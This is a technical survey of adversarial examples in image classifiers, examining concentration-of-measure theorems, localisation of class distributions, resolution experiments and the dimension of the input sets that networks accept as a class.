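The definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original and the change is too small to affect the correct label, but otherwise they can conflict. Suppose the correct class of a number is its sign, and the classifier always returns the sign. Changing 0.01 to −0.01 produces an adversarial example under the changed-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions, although the classifier's new answer is right. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition. A theorem about "adversarial examples" can therefore be true without implying that the classifier makes any mistake.

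### Why noise fails where an attack succeeds

Concentration gives a good explanation of why networks tolerate random noise much better than deliberate changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, study two classes that fill two balls of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The centres lie at $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ on the first coordinate axis, and the classifier returns the sign of the first coordinate. For data spread evenly over the balls, they prove three bounds:

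- The classifier mislabels at most a share $\tfrac12(1-\epsilon^2)^{n/2}$ of inputs.
- A chosen perturbation of length $\delta\ge\epsilon$ can produce a wrong label for all but a share $\tfrac12(1-(\delta-\epsilon)^2)^{n/2}$.
- A random perturbation of length up to $\delta$ produces a wrong label with probability at most $\big(1-(\tfrac{\epsilon}{1+\delta})^2\big)^{n/2}$.

With $n=10{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the classifier mislabels at most two inputs in a million. A chosen perturbation can flip the label of all but about two inputs in a million, while a random one flips the label with probability at most about 3 in 100,000.

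The first coordinate of a random input has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. Most inputs are therefore about 0.05, or five standard deviations, from the boundary, and hardly any fall on the wrong side. The attacker applies the whole perturbation of length 0.1 to the first coordinate, which moves a typical input across the boundary. Random noise of the same length spreads over all 10,000 coordinates and moves the first one by about 0.001. In a Gaussian approximation, the error rate under this noise is about 3 in ten million, almost the same as without it. Even noise of length 2.5 changes only about 3% of the labels.

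In this model, a successful attack also transfers to other inputs, since subtracting 0.1 from the first coordinate fools the classifier on almost every member of the second class. But this shift moves the second ball exactly onto the first, so the altered inputs are indistinguishable from genuine members of the first class, and no classifier could label both groups correctly. The model therefore explains the gap between noise and attack for any boundary close to the data, but not why a network's boundary lies so close to photographs whose correct label the attack does not change.

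Sutton and colleagues measured the gap in trained networks for the 2024 version of the paper. They split three small data sets into pairs of classes and trained a separate network for each pair, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes. They looked for the shortest adversarial perturbation along the gradient of the loss, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. The table gives results for test images, with medians over pairs of classes for the small data sets. The last three columns count vulnerable images whose predicted class changed under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations. GTSRB is a data set of German traffic signs.

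| Data and network | Images vulnerable to the attack | Noise up to 2 times as long | Noise up to 5 times | Noise up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB pairs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

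The pattern fits the model, but the measured crossing rate is too high for a flat boundary at the measured distance. For CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as the distance to such a boundary would cross it with a probability of at most one in ten million per attempt, or 0.02% over 2,000 attempts, compared with the measured 41%. The attack searched along only one direction, so it probably missed shorter perturbations. A flat boundary about 37% closer than the attack indicated could produce the measured figure. Another possible reason is that the boundaries curve around the image.

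Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods based on random noise, including randomised smoothing, need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This is true when searching for adversarial examples with noise about as long as the attack, but randomised smoothing avoids the problem by using much longer noise. With a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 and crosses a flat boundary 0.5 away in 2.3% of cases, which is often enough to measure with a few thousand samples.

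They also report that the gap disappears when the classes touch, but it remains when chosen and random perturbations have the same length. In this version of the model, each class fills half a ball and the flat faces meet at the boundary. Random noise as long as the ball's radius changes about a quarter of the labels, however large $n$ is. But the typical distance to the boundary shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so this noise is far longer than an attack needs to be. With $n=10{,}000$, a chosen perturbation of length 0.02 changes the labels of about 95% of inputs, and a random one of the same length changes about 0.6%.

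### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied perturbations that do not change the correct label. Their two classes were spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with perturbations that kept each point on its own sphere, so any change in the predicted label was an error.

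The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Below 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors in fully trained networks.

Their theorem relates the average distance $d(E)$ from a random point of the inner sphere to the set of errors $E$ to the network's accuracy $p$ there. Up to a constant close to 1,

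$$d(E)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. In high dimensions, even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. For $n=500$, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling this distance requires an error rate of about two in a million.

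The argument assumes that the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and that the classifier makes some errors on it. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three kinds, and the average distance from a data point to the nearest error was always close to the theoretical limit. On this data set, then, only perfect accuracy prevents adversarial examples. One of the three kinds of network always has an ellipsoid as its boundary, and 500 numbers determine whether it makes errors. With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 numbers fell within the correct range and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most of the numbers fell outside that range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million test points because the deviations averaged out on random inputs.

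For photographs, the doubtful premise is that the data are evenly spread. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a set that contains about 1% of MNIST images and is on average 6.59 away from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of images, and its error set was on average only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore allows errors to be about five times as far away as this network's. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raises both robustness and the clean error rate, which would be impossible if ordinary networks were already close to a limit of this kind.

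### Errors in any concentrated space

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend the argument from spheres to every space whose concentration function falls rapidly. They too use the error-region definition and assume that the classifier makes some errors.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the errors $E$ have probability greater than $\alpha(b)$, but at most half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error. The remaining inputs have probability at least one half, so all but at most a share $\alpha(b)$ of the space lies within $b$ of them. Since $E$ has probability greater than $\alpha(b)$, some error must lie within $b$ of a remaining input. This contradicts the definition of the remaining inputs, so more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error. Applying the concentration function to this majority then shows that almost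 all inputs lie within some larger distance of an error.

On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, a step of 0.052 is enough to reach a misclassified point from half of the inputs, and a step of 0.104 is enough from 99% of them. A grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 27.7, and on a sphere of that radius the two steps would be 1.4 and 2.9. Both exceed the commonly used perturbation limit of 0.5, so even data spread evenly over the sphere would not guarantee attacks as small as those that fool real networks.

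The theorem also covers inputs made of $n$ independent coordinates, where the distance between two inputs is the number of coordinates that differ. The concentration function is then at most $2e^{-b^2/n}$. For a classifier with 3,072 input coordinates and a 1% error rate, changing 128 coordinates is enough to reach a misclassified input from half of all inputs, and changing 256 is enough from 99% of them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) strengthens such results by showing that an attacker can also find these misclassified inputs in polynomial time. But the pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether photographs form a concentrated space.

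### Perfect classifiers on the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the assumption that the classifier makes errors. They use the corrupted-instance definition, and their theorem for images has these premises:

- Each class has a probability density on the cube $[0,1]^n$. For class $c$ it never exceeds $U_c$, where a density of 1 means an even spread over the whole cube.
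- The classifier gives every point of the cube a label.
- It assigns at most half of the cube's volume to class $c$. At most one class can violate this.

A random member of class $c$ is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The exponent in the published theorem is misprinted as $-2\pi\epsilon^2$. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects it.

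The points that the classifier does not assign to class $c$ fill at least half of the cube, so the region farther than $\epsilon$ from them has volume at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$. If the density of class $c$ is at most $U_c$, then at most a fraction $U_c e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}/(2\pi\epsilon)$ of the class lies in that region. For $U_c=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, at least 99.3% of the class is either already misclassified or can be misclassified after a perturbation of size at most 1.

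If $U_c=1$ for every class, however, all classes have the same distribution, and no classifier can tell them apart. If ten classes instead divide the cube evenly, each has a density of 10, and the theorem still gives 93% at $\epsilon=1$. A perfect classifier's boundaries are then the true class boundaries, so an attack that crosses them also changes the correct label. The theorem is valid here, but its "adversarial examples" are inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

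The theorem also gives no useful bound for the usual ℓ∞ attacks, because its ℓ∞ bound is the same as its ℓ2 bound and is informative only when $\epsilon$ is a large part of the whole brightness range. A better proof would not remove this limitation. If the first value alone determines the label, and the boundary is at 0.5, changing every value by 8/255 can change the label in only about 3% of the cube's volume on each side of the boundary.

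### The premise that classes are spread out

The theorem gives no information once $U_c$ reaches $2\pi\epsilon\,e^{\pi\epsilon^2}$. This threshold is only 6.9 at the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and about 148,000 at 1.74, the ℓ2 length of a full 8/255 perturbation on CIFAR-10. If a class uses only half the brightness range in one of an image's 3,072 values, its density doubles. Three such values are enough to make the theorem uninformative at 0.5, and 18 are enough at 1.74. Photographs are much more restricted than that, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If they lie exactly on a data manifold, their density is infinite.

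Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this exception but reply that adding a little noise to every pixel thickens the manifold and gives it positive volume, so the theorem can be applied to the thickened data. The density is then finite, but it may still be far too high for the bound to be informative. They also consider a classifier that can answer "don't know", but an attacker could then push images into that category.

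Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues suggest that dimension alone is not the cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of $b\times b$ identical pixels, and proved that this increases the best possible robustness in the ℓ2 norm by exactly the factor $b$, so the achievable robustness per pixel stays the same. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule, while ordinary ones became more vulnerable as the digits grew. Enlarged digits with 3,136 values were also much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which are spread over more of the cube.

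Another way to rescue the inevitability claim is to look for concentration inside the data manifold. Mahloujifar and colleagues mention a 2018 argument by Fawzi and colleagues, who assume that a smooth generator turns Gaussian random numbers into images. Gaussian inputs are concentrated in the sense that at least 97.7% of them lie within distance 2 of any set that holds half the probability. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, moving an input by 2 moves the image by at most $2L$. How small this is compared with the distance between images depends on the number $k$ of random inputs. For a linear generator that stretches every direction by $L$, two random images are typically $L\sqrt{2k}$ apart. With $k=3{,}072$, $2L$ is 2.6% of that distance, but with $k=26$, a high nearest-neighbour estimate of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension, it is 28%. A low intrinsic dimension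 therefore weakens this argument too.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality on a different space, the group of rotations. Like the earlier theorems about random ReLU networks, its result applies to untrained networks.

### Localised distributions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn the question round and ask what data must look like if a robust classifier exists. Their starting point is that people recognise images robustly, which is hard to square with a general impossibility. They call a class concentrated if most of its probability lies in a set of very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure. In this terminology, a distribution $q$ is localised if some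 set $S$ satisfies

$$q(S)\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\epsilon}.$$

Pal and colleagues scale the data to fit inside the unit ball. They prove that if some classifier has an error rate of at most $\delta$ under all ℓ2 perturbations up to $\epsilon$, at least one class must be localised with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. If all $K$ classes are equally common, every class must be localised, with $K\delta$ in place of $\delta$. The inputs that a classifier labels robustly lie at least $\epsilon$ inside the region it assigns to their class, and in high dimensions this inner part has only a tiny fraction of the region's volume. For example, removing an outer layer of thickness $\epsilon$ from an $n$-dimensional unit ball leaves a fraction $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of its volume, which is less than $e^{-n\epsilon}$.

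For CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.5 corresponds to $\epsilon=0.018$ after rescaling, and the remaining fraction is about $10^{-24}$. The requirement is still mild, because a class that used only 98.2% of the brightness range in each of the 3,072 values would occupy a similarly small fraction of the cube.

Localisation is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong localisation, which requires each class $k$ to have at least $1-\delta$ of its probability in its own set $S_k$ and at most $\gamma$ of it within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. A robust classifier then exists, with an error of at most $\delta+\gamma$ under perturbations up to $\epsilon$. It gives label $k$ to every point within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$, except points that are also within $\epsilon$ of another class's set.

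One of their examples shows how this avoids the theorem for the sphere. The points in the first class have distances from a fixed point $P$ that are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and a flat boundary separates the two. A perturbation of length 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across the boundary, and almost none of the second, because most of the second class lies near the equator. The density of the first class is infinite at $P$, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information.

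Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled CIFAR-10 images were always more than twice the perturbation budget apart, which suggests that real classes may be strongly localised. But the theorem guarantees only that a robust classifier exists, not that training finds it. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018) argue in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* that localisation causes adversarial vulnerability. They reason that a flexible classifier can do well in thousands of dimensions only if the data occupy a small part of the space, and that its output elsewhere is then close to random. Their informal argument again explains the vulnerability of trained networks by the normal directions that training leaves undetermined, but it gives no reason to think that this vulnerability is unavoidable.

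### Experiments at different resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both localisation and vulnerability on the same pictures shrunk to different sizes. They used the data sets VegSeed (4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (17,411 images from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator).

To measure localisation, they enclosed all images of a class in a box aligned with the class's principal directions and computed

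$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{n}.$$

A value of $\lambda$ means the box's sides have a geometric mean of $e^{-\lambda}$, compared with 1 for the cube. The table gives the average over classes and the value for a box around images from the whole data set.

| Data set | Classes, 32 × 32 | Classes, 96 × 96 | Whole set, 32 × 32 | Whole set, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
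| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the average side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. These values make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues useless. A class inside such a box has a density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere, so the bound can be informative only if the attacker's mean squared error per value exceeds roughly $\lambda/\pi$. For $\lambda=0.80$ this threshold is 0.25, which means changing every value by half the brightness range. The attacks in the study needed a mean squared error of less than 0.001.

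The exact values of $\lambda$ are less reliable. A box fitted to images in $n$ dimensions has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A 96 × 96 picture has 27,648 values, but VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed each picture to make 36 to 100 altered versions of it, for a total of at least 30,000 per class. They present this as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class. Even with 30,000 independent Gaussian images, fitting the principal directions to the sample would inflate $\lambda$ by about 0.4 at 96 × 96 and 0.03 at 32 × 32, according to a standard random-matrix calculation. Versions of the same few hundred pictures are not independent, so the true error may be larger. New images may also fall outside a box fitted to the available ones.

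None of this is likely to make the bound hold, since it already fails at 32 × 32 by a factor of several hundred. The whole-set values matter more for robustness. Most of the localisation is a property of the whole data set, because all its pictures are smooth in similar ways. The figures therefore support the necessary condition of Pal and colleagues but do not show that the classes are far enough apart to meet the sufficient one.

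### Mean squared error and total length

The attack experiments used images with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues combined four network designs with four treatments: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and denoising of the input. With four sizes and three data sets, this gave 192 networks. For each network, they searched for the smallest adversarial perturbation of every correctly classified image and recorded the mean squared error per value at which 90% of the attacks succeeded.

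This error fell as the images got larger, including for the most robust network at each size. It fell 15-fold for VegSeed, 6-fold for Food-30 and 22-fold for ResynthDB between 64 and 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe this as a curse of dimensionality.

However, mean squared error is an average over all the values in an image, and a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one. The total ℓ2 length of a perturbation is $\sqrt{n\cdot\mathrm{MSE}}$, where $n$ is three times the number of pixels. The table converts the mean squared errors for the most robust networks to ℓ2 lengths.

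| Data set and measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, mean squared error × 10⁶ | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| VegSeed, ℓ2 length | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| Food-30, mean squared error × 10⁶ | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| Food-30, ℓ2 length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB, mean squared error × 10⁶ | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 |
| ResynthDB, ℓ2 length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

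The trend disappears after the conversion. The ℓ2 length needed to fool the best network rises steadily for Food-30, dips and then rises for VegSeed, and changes little for ResynthDB. Some networks do become more vulnerable by both measures. For example, the length falls from 0.29 to 0.16 for the undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB. The traces that distinguish image generators may lie in fine detail, which shrinking the images removes.

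Both measures are valid, but mean squared error is closer to how visible a change is, because the picture's own length as a vector grows with its side. If a perturbation stayed equally strong at every pixel as the side grew from 64 to 400 pixels, it would become 6.25 times as long. The measured lengths grew by factors of only 1.3 to 2.6, so attacks on larger pictures are longer overall but fainter at each pixel.

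The study also covers targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that, for spread-out classes, reaching a region of volume $V$ adds at most about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V)/\pi}$ to the ℓ2 distance. For one of 15 equal regions this is 0.93, and its effect on mean squared error becomes negligible as $n$ grows. The theorem relies on the same density assumption as the untargeted one, so it is also uninformative for these pictures. In the experiments, the average targeted attack on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. For ResynthDB the ratio rose from 3.5 to 3.9. The extra ℓ2 distance for VegSeed was 2.7 at the smallest size and 2.3 at the largest, well above 0.93, and for Food-30 it grew from 1.7 to 3.2.

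Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the fall in mean squared error comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. A simple construction counts against geometry. Suppose a classifier for 256 × 256 pictures averages each block of 4 × 4 pixels and passes the result to a 64 × 64 classifier. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a perturbation, so the combined classifier tolerates at least as large an error as the small one. For VegSeed, apart from small differences in how the pictures are shrunk, the combined classifier would have about nine times the tolerance of the best 256 × 256 classifier in the study, but only the small classifier's clean accuracy, which was typically lower. The extra vulnerability at high resolution comes from fine detail that the networks use, and a classifier can avoid it by giving up whatever accuracy that detail provides.

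## The set of inputs a network assigns to a class

The manifold accounts and the inevitability theorems start from where the data lie. Salvatore and colleagues start instead from the set of inputs a network classifies as, say, a cat. They propose that this set extends in almost every direction of the input space, so any image is close to an input the network confidently labels a cat.

### Perceptual manifolds

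For a network with $D$ input values, the perceptual manifold of class $c$ is the set

$$P_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

Strictly speaking, this set has all $D$ dimensions wherever it is not empty, so it is not a thin surface, despite its name. This is because a network that gives an image a probability of 0.95 also gives more than 0.9 to every image close enough to it. Only a less strict measure of dimension can distinguish one network from another.

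To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from a noise image whose colour values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly move the image along the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x)$, clip any value that leaves the range, and stop when the probability passes the threshold. This amounts to a targeted attack on a noise image with no limit on the size of the perturbation. For CIFAR-10 they collected up to a million samples per class.

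Their main measure is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it equals

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, so variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18=2$. If ten directions have variance 1 and the other 3,062 have none, the ratio is 10. If those 3,062 directions each have a variance of 0.001 instead, the ratio rises to 17, while the number of directions with nonzero variance (the strict dimension) rises to 3,072. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the ratio as a soft count of these directions.

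The ratio does not account for bending. For example, it is 100 for the one-dimensional curve that Stanczuk and colleagues used, $(\sin t,\sin 2t,\dots,\sin 100t)$. Salvatore and colleagues therefore also estimate intrinsic dimension from each sample's two nearest neighbours. For the networks' sets, these estimates keep rising with the number of samples, so they are lower bounds.

### Measured dimensions

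| Network | Input values | Participation ratio, accepted inputs | Participation ratio, photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

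CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues choose a prompt, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and accept any image whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the prompt's embedding. The nonsense prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave a set of practically the same dimension as the sets for meaningful prompts. The threshold is very strict, since photographs that match a vague prompt typically score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25. Typical photographs of a cat are therefore not in CLIP's set for "cat".

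Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between the last two columns exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. With ten distinguishable steps in each direction, a 10-dimensional set contains $10^{10}$ different images and a 3,060-dimensional one contains $10^{3060}$. But dimension alone does not determine volume. A cube with sides of 0.5 has all 3,072 dimensions but fills only about $10^{-925}$ of the space of possible images.

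### Robustness, dimension and distance

If large accepted sets cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have sets that are lower-dimensional and farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although no network was trained to target it. The average squared distance from a noise image to the set was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. The same trends appeared on ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8.

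Samples from standard networks looked like static. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 and produced nothing recognisable. The nearest-neighbour figures are less consistent, with an estimate of 2,138 for dogs in the more robust of these two networks and a lower bound of 295 in the less robust one. The main directions of variation in the robust networks' sets were hardly closer to those of photographs than expected by chance.

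A simple model links dimension to distance. Suppose the accepted set is a filled ellipsoid that extends in $d$ directions and has no thickness in the other $D-d$. Its centre and the starting image are independent random points of the cube. Each of their coordinates has variance $1/12$, so the difference between them has variance $1/6$ in every direction. Reaching the ellipsoid's flat subspace therefore adds $(D-d)/6$ to the expected squared distance. Within that subspace, the image is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre. If $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, this gives

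$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\Big(\max\big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\big\}\Big)^2 .$$

For $D=3{,}072$ and $d=10$, the first term is 510, and the second is zero if $R$ is at least 1.3. For $d=3{,}060$, the first term is 2. If the ellipsoid has the same variance as uniform noise, $R$ is 15.97 and the second term is 44, for a total of 46. Salvatore and colleagues give about 500 for $d=10$ and about 50 for $d=3{,}060$.

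At the upper end, the remaining distance therefore depends almost entirely on the set's size. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would have an expected squared distance of 468, hardly closer than the 10-dimensional set. The measured value of 600 exceeds 512, the model's maximum, which applies when the set is a single point. This may be because the sampled images have more extreme colour values than the model's random centres. The search may also have missed the nearest accepted input.

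Salvatore and colleagues checked that distances from photographs behave like distances from noise. For the class "truck", the two were strongly correlated across networks, with photographs slightly closer to the class. These distances are larger than margins, because a sample has to reach a particular class with high confidence, whereas an attack only has to make some wrong class score highest. A squared distance of 600 is a length of 24.5, fourteen times that of a full 8/255 perturbation, yet attacks limited to 8/255 still fool the best CIFAR-10 network on about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right.

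The fixed threshold also makes the comparison depend on confidence. Robust ImageNet networks typically give 60% to 70% probability to images they classify correctly, so a threshold of 0.8 excludes many of those images from the networks' sets. Dividing all scores by ten would shrink the sets further without changing any decision. With two classes, a probability of at least 0.9 requires a score margin of at least 2.2, so after the division an input would need an original margin of at least 22.

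### The influence of the starting images

A standard network needs only a tiny change to a noise image before it confidently sees a cat, so the samples remain almost pure noise. Chun and colleagues show that a finite sample lowers the participation ratio. When every pixel is observed, the estimate from $P$ samples of data with true ratio $\gamma$ satisfies roughly

$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1\gamma .$$

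A million images of uniform noise would therefore have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 131,000 at ImageNet size, close to the figures for standard networks. An online critique of the work reports that starting from images of one uniform colour gave a ratio of about 3. Such images vary only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so this estimate also matches the starting images. Neither estimate reliably measures the dimension of the whole set.

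Comparisons between networks are more informative, because all the networks started from the same kind of noise. But the participation ratio can fall just because the search has to move farther. If the search leaves the starting noise intact and adds movement with an average squared length of 61, varying equally in ten directions, the ratio drops from 3,072 to 250. The correlations with dimension and with distance may therefore both reflect the fact that robust networks require larger changes before they become confident.

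In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training image outside the target class instead of from noise. They took random flat slices through the image and searched each slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% probability. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the input dimension $D$, so the dimension of the smallest slice that reliably works gives an estimate of the codimension of the set of such inputs. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 random directions were enough, which implies that the set has a dimension above 3,000. This supports the claim that the accepted sets are easy to reach from almost anywhere, although the search did not limit the distance from the starting image.

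However, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional sets were more robust to Gaussian noise and common image corruptions. Larger training sets and wider networks raised the dimension. Random labels lowered it, as did averaging several networks, even though averaging improves accuracy. None of these tests used adversarial attacks, so they do not contradict the 2026 correlation, but they show that a lower dimension does not generally mean a better classifier.

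Fort and colleagues also give a participation ratio of about 260 for photographs of a CIFAR-10 class, but this conflicts with their report that 98 directions contain 90% of the variance. Under the formula above, that limits the ratio to about 121. The later value of 10 is therefore more credible. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match the photographs.

### Photographs and human perception

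The comparison with people has a different weakness. Salvatore and colleagues used only photographs to measure the set of pictures that people would call a cat, but people also recognise cats in drawings, noisy pictures and photographs surrounded by static. A fair test would compare everything the network accepts as a cat with everything people would accept as one.

The difference can be very large. A person can still see the cat in a 32 × 32 photograph placed in the middle of a 224 × 224 field of random static, even though every value in the static varies independently. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per colour value, the combined pictures have a ratio of about 33,000. CLIP's 135,000 is still larger, but by a factor of four instead of several thousand.

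Many inputs that networks accept look meaningless to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from white noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a particular photograph. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. When the images were matched at the late layers of ten standard vision networks, people's accuracy was close to chance, although the networks still recognised the images. The same mismatch appeared in networks trained without labels and in networks that recognise spoken words, so it is not specific to the 0.9 threshold or to image classifiers.

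A confident label for static, however, is an indirect test of whether a network distinguishes cats from dogs as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* points out that classifiers learn to distinguish object classes from one another, not from arbitrary non-objects. Its experiment used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures with object-like forms, each designed to make two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels.

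Each of the four networks agreed with people on about half of the pictures designed to target it. The average had to be near 50%, because every answer matched one network and contradicted the other, but one network could have done much better than the rest, and none did. Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these seventeen, higher robust accuracy was not associated with more agreement with people. They were all highly ranked models, so the comparison might miss a trend that appears over a wider range of robustness.

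### Cause or by-product

Robustness does not always require the dimension of a network's accepted sets to approach that of human concepts, although Salvatore and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose the only natural images are all black or all white, and the network classifies by average brightness, with a sharp transition at 0.5. Each accepted set is then almost half of the cube and has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. Yet every natural image is 27.7 from the boundary, as far as a uniformly grey image is from a black one.

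Two hypothetical hybrid networks show that low dimension and robustness on ordinary photographs need not occur together. Suppose a program could tell whether an input lies within an ℓ2 distance of 10 of some photograph. Uniform noise is typically at least 16 away, while a full 8/255 perturbation moves an image by 1.74. The first hybrid uses a robust network near photographs and a standard one everywhere else. It keeps its robust accuracy, but sampling from noise would give it a dimension of about 3,060. The second uses a standard network near photographs and assigns all classes equal probability elsewhere. Its accepted sets would have a participation ratio of roughly 23, but attacks at 8/255 would still reduce its accuracy to about zero.

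Low dimension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, although it could still contribute to the robustness of networks trained in the usual ways. Alternatively, adversarial training may make a network less sensitive to its input, near both photographs and noise. Gradient ascent would then have to move a noise image farther to reach high confidence, and the lower measured dimension would be a by-product of the reduced sensitivity.

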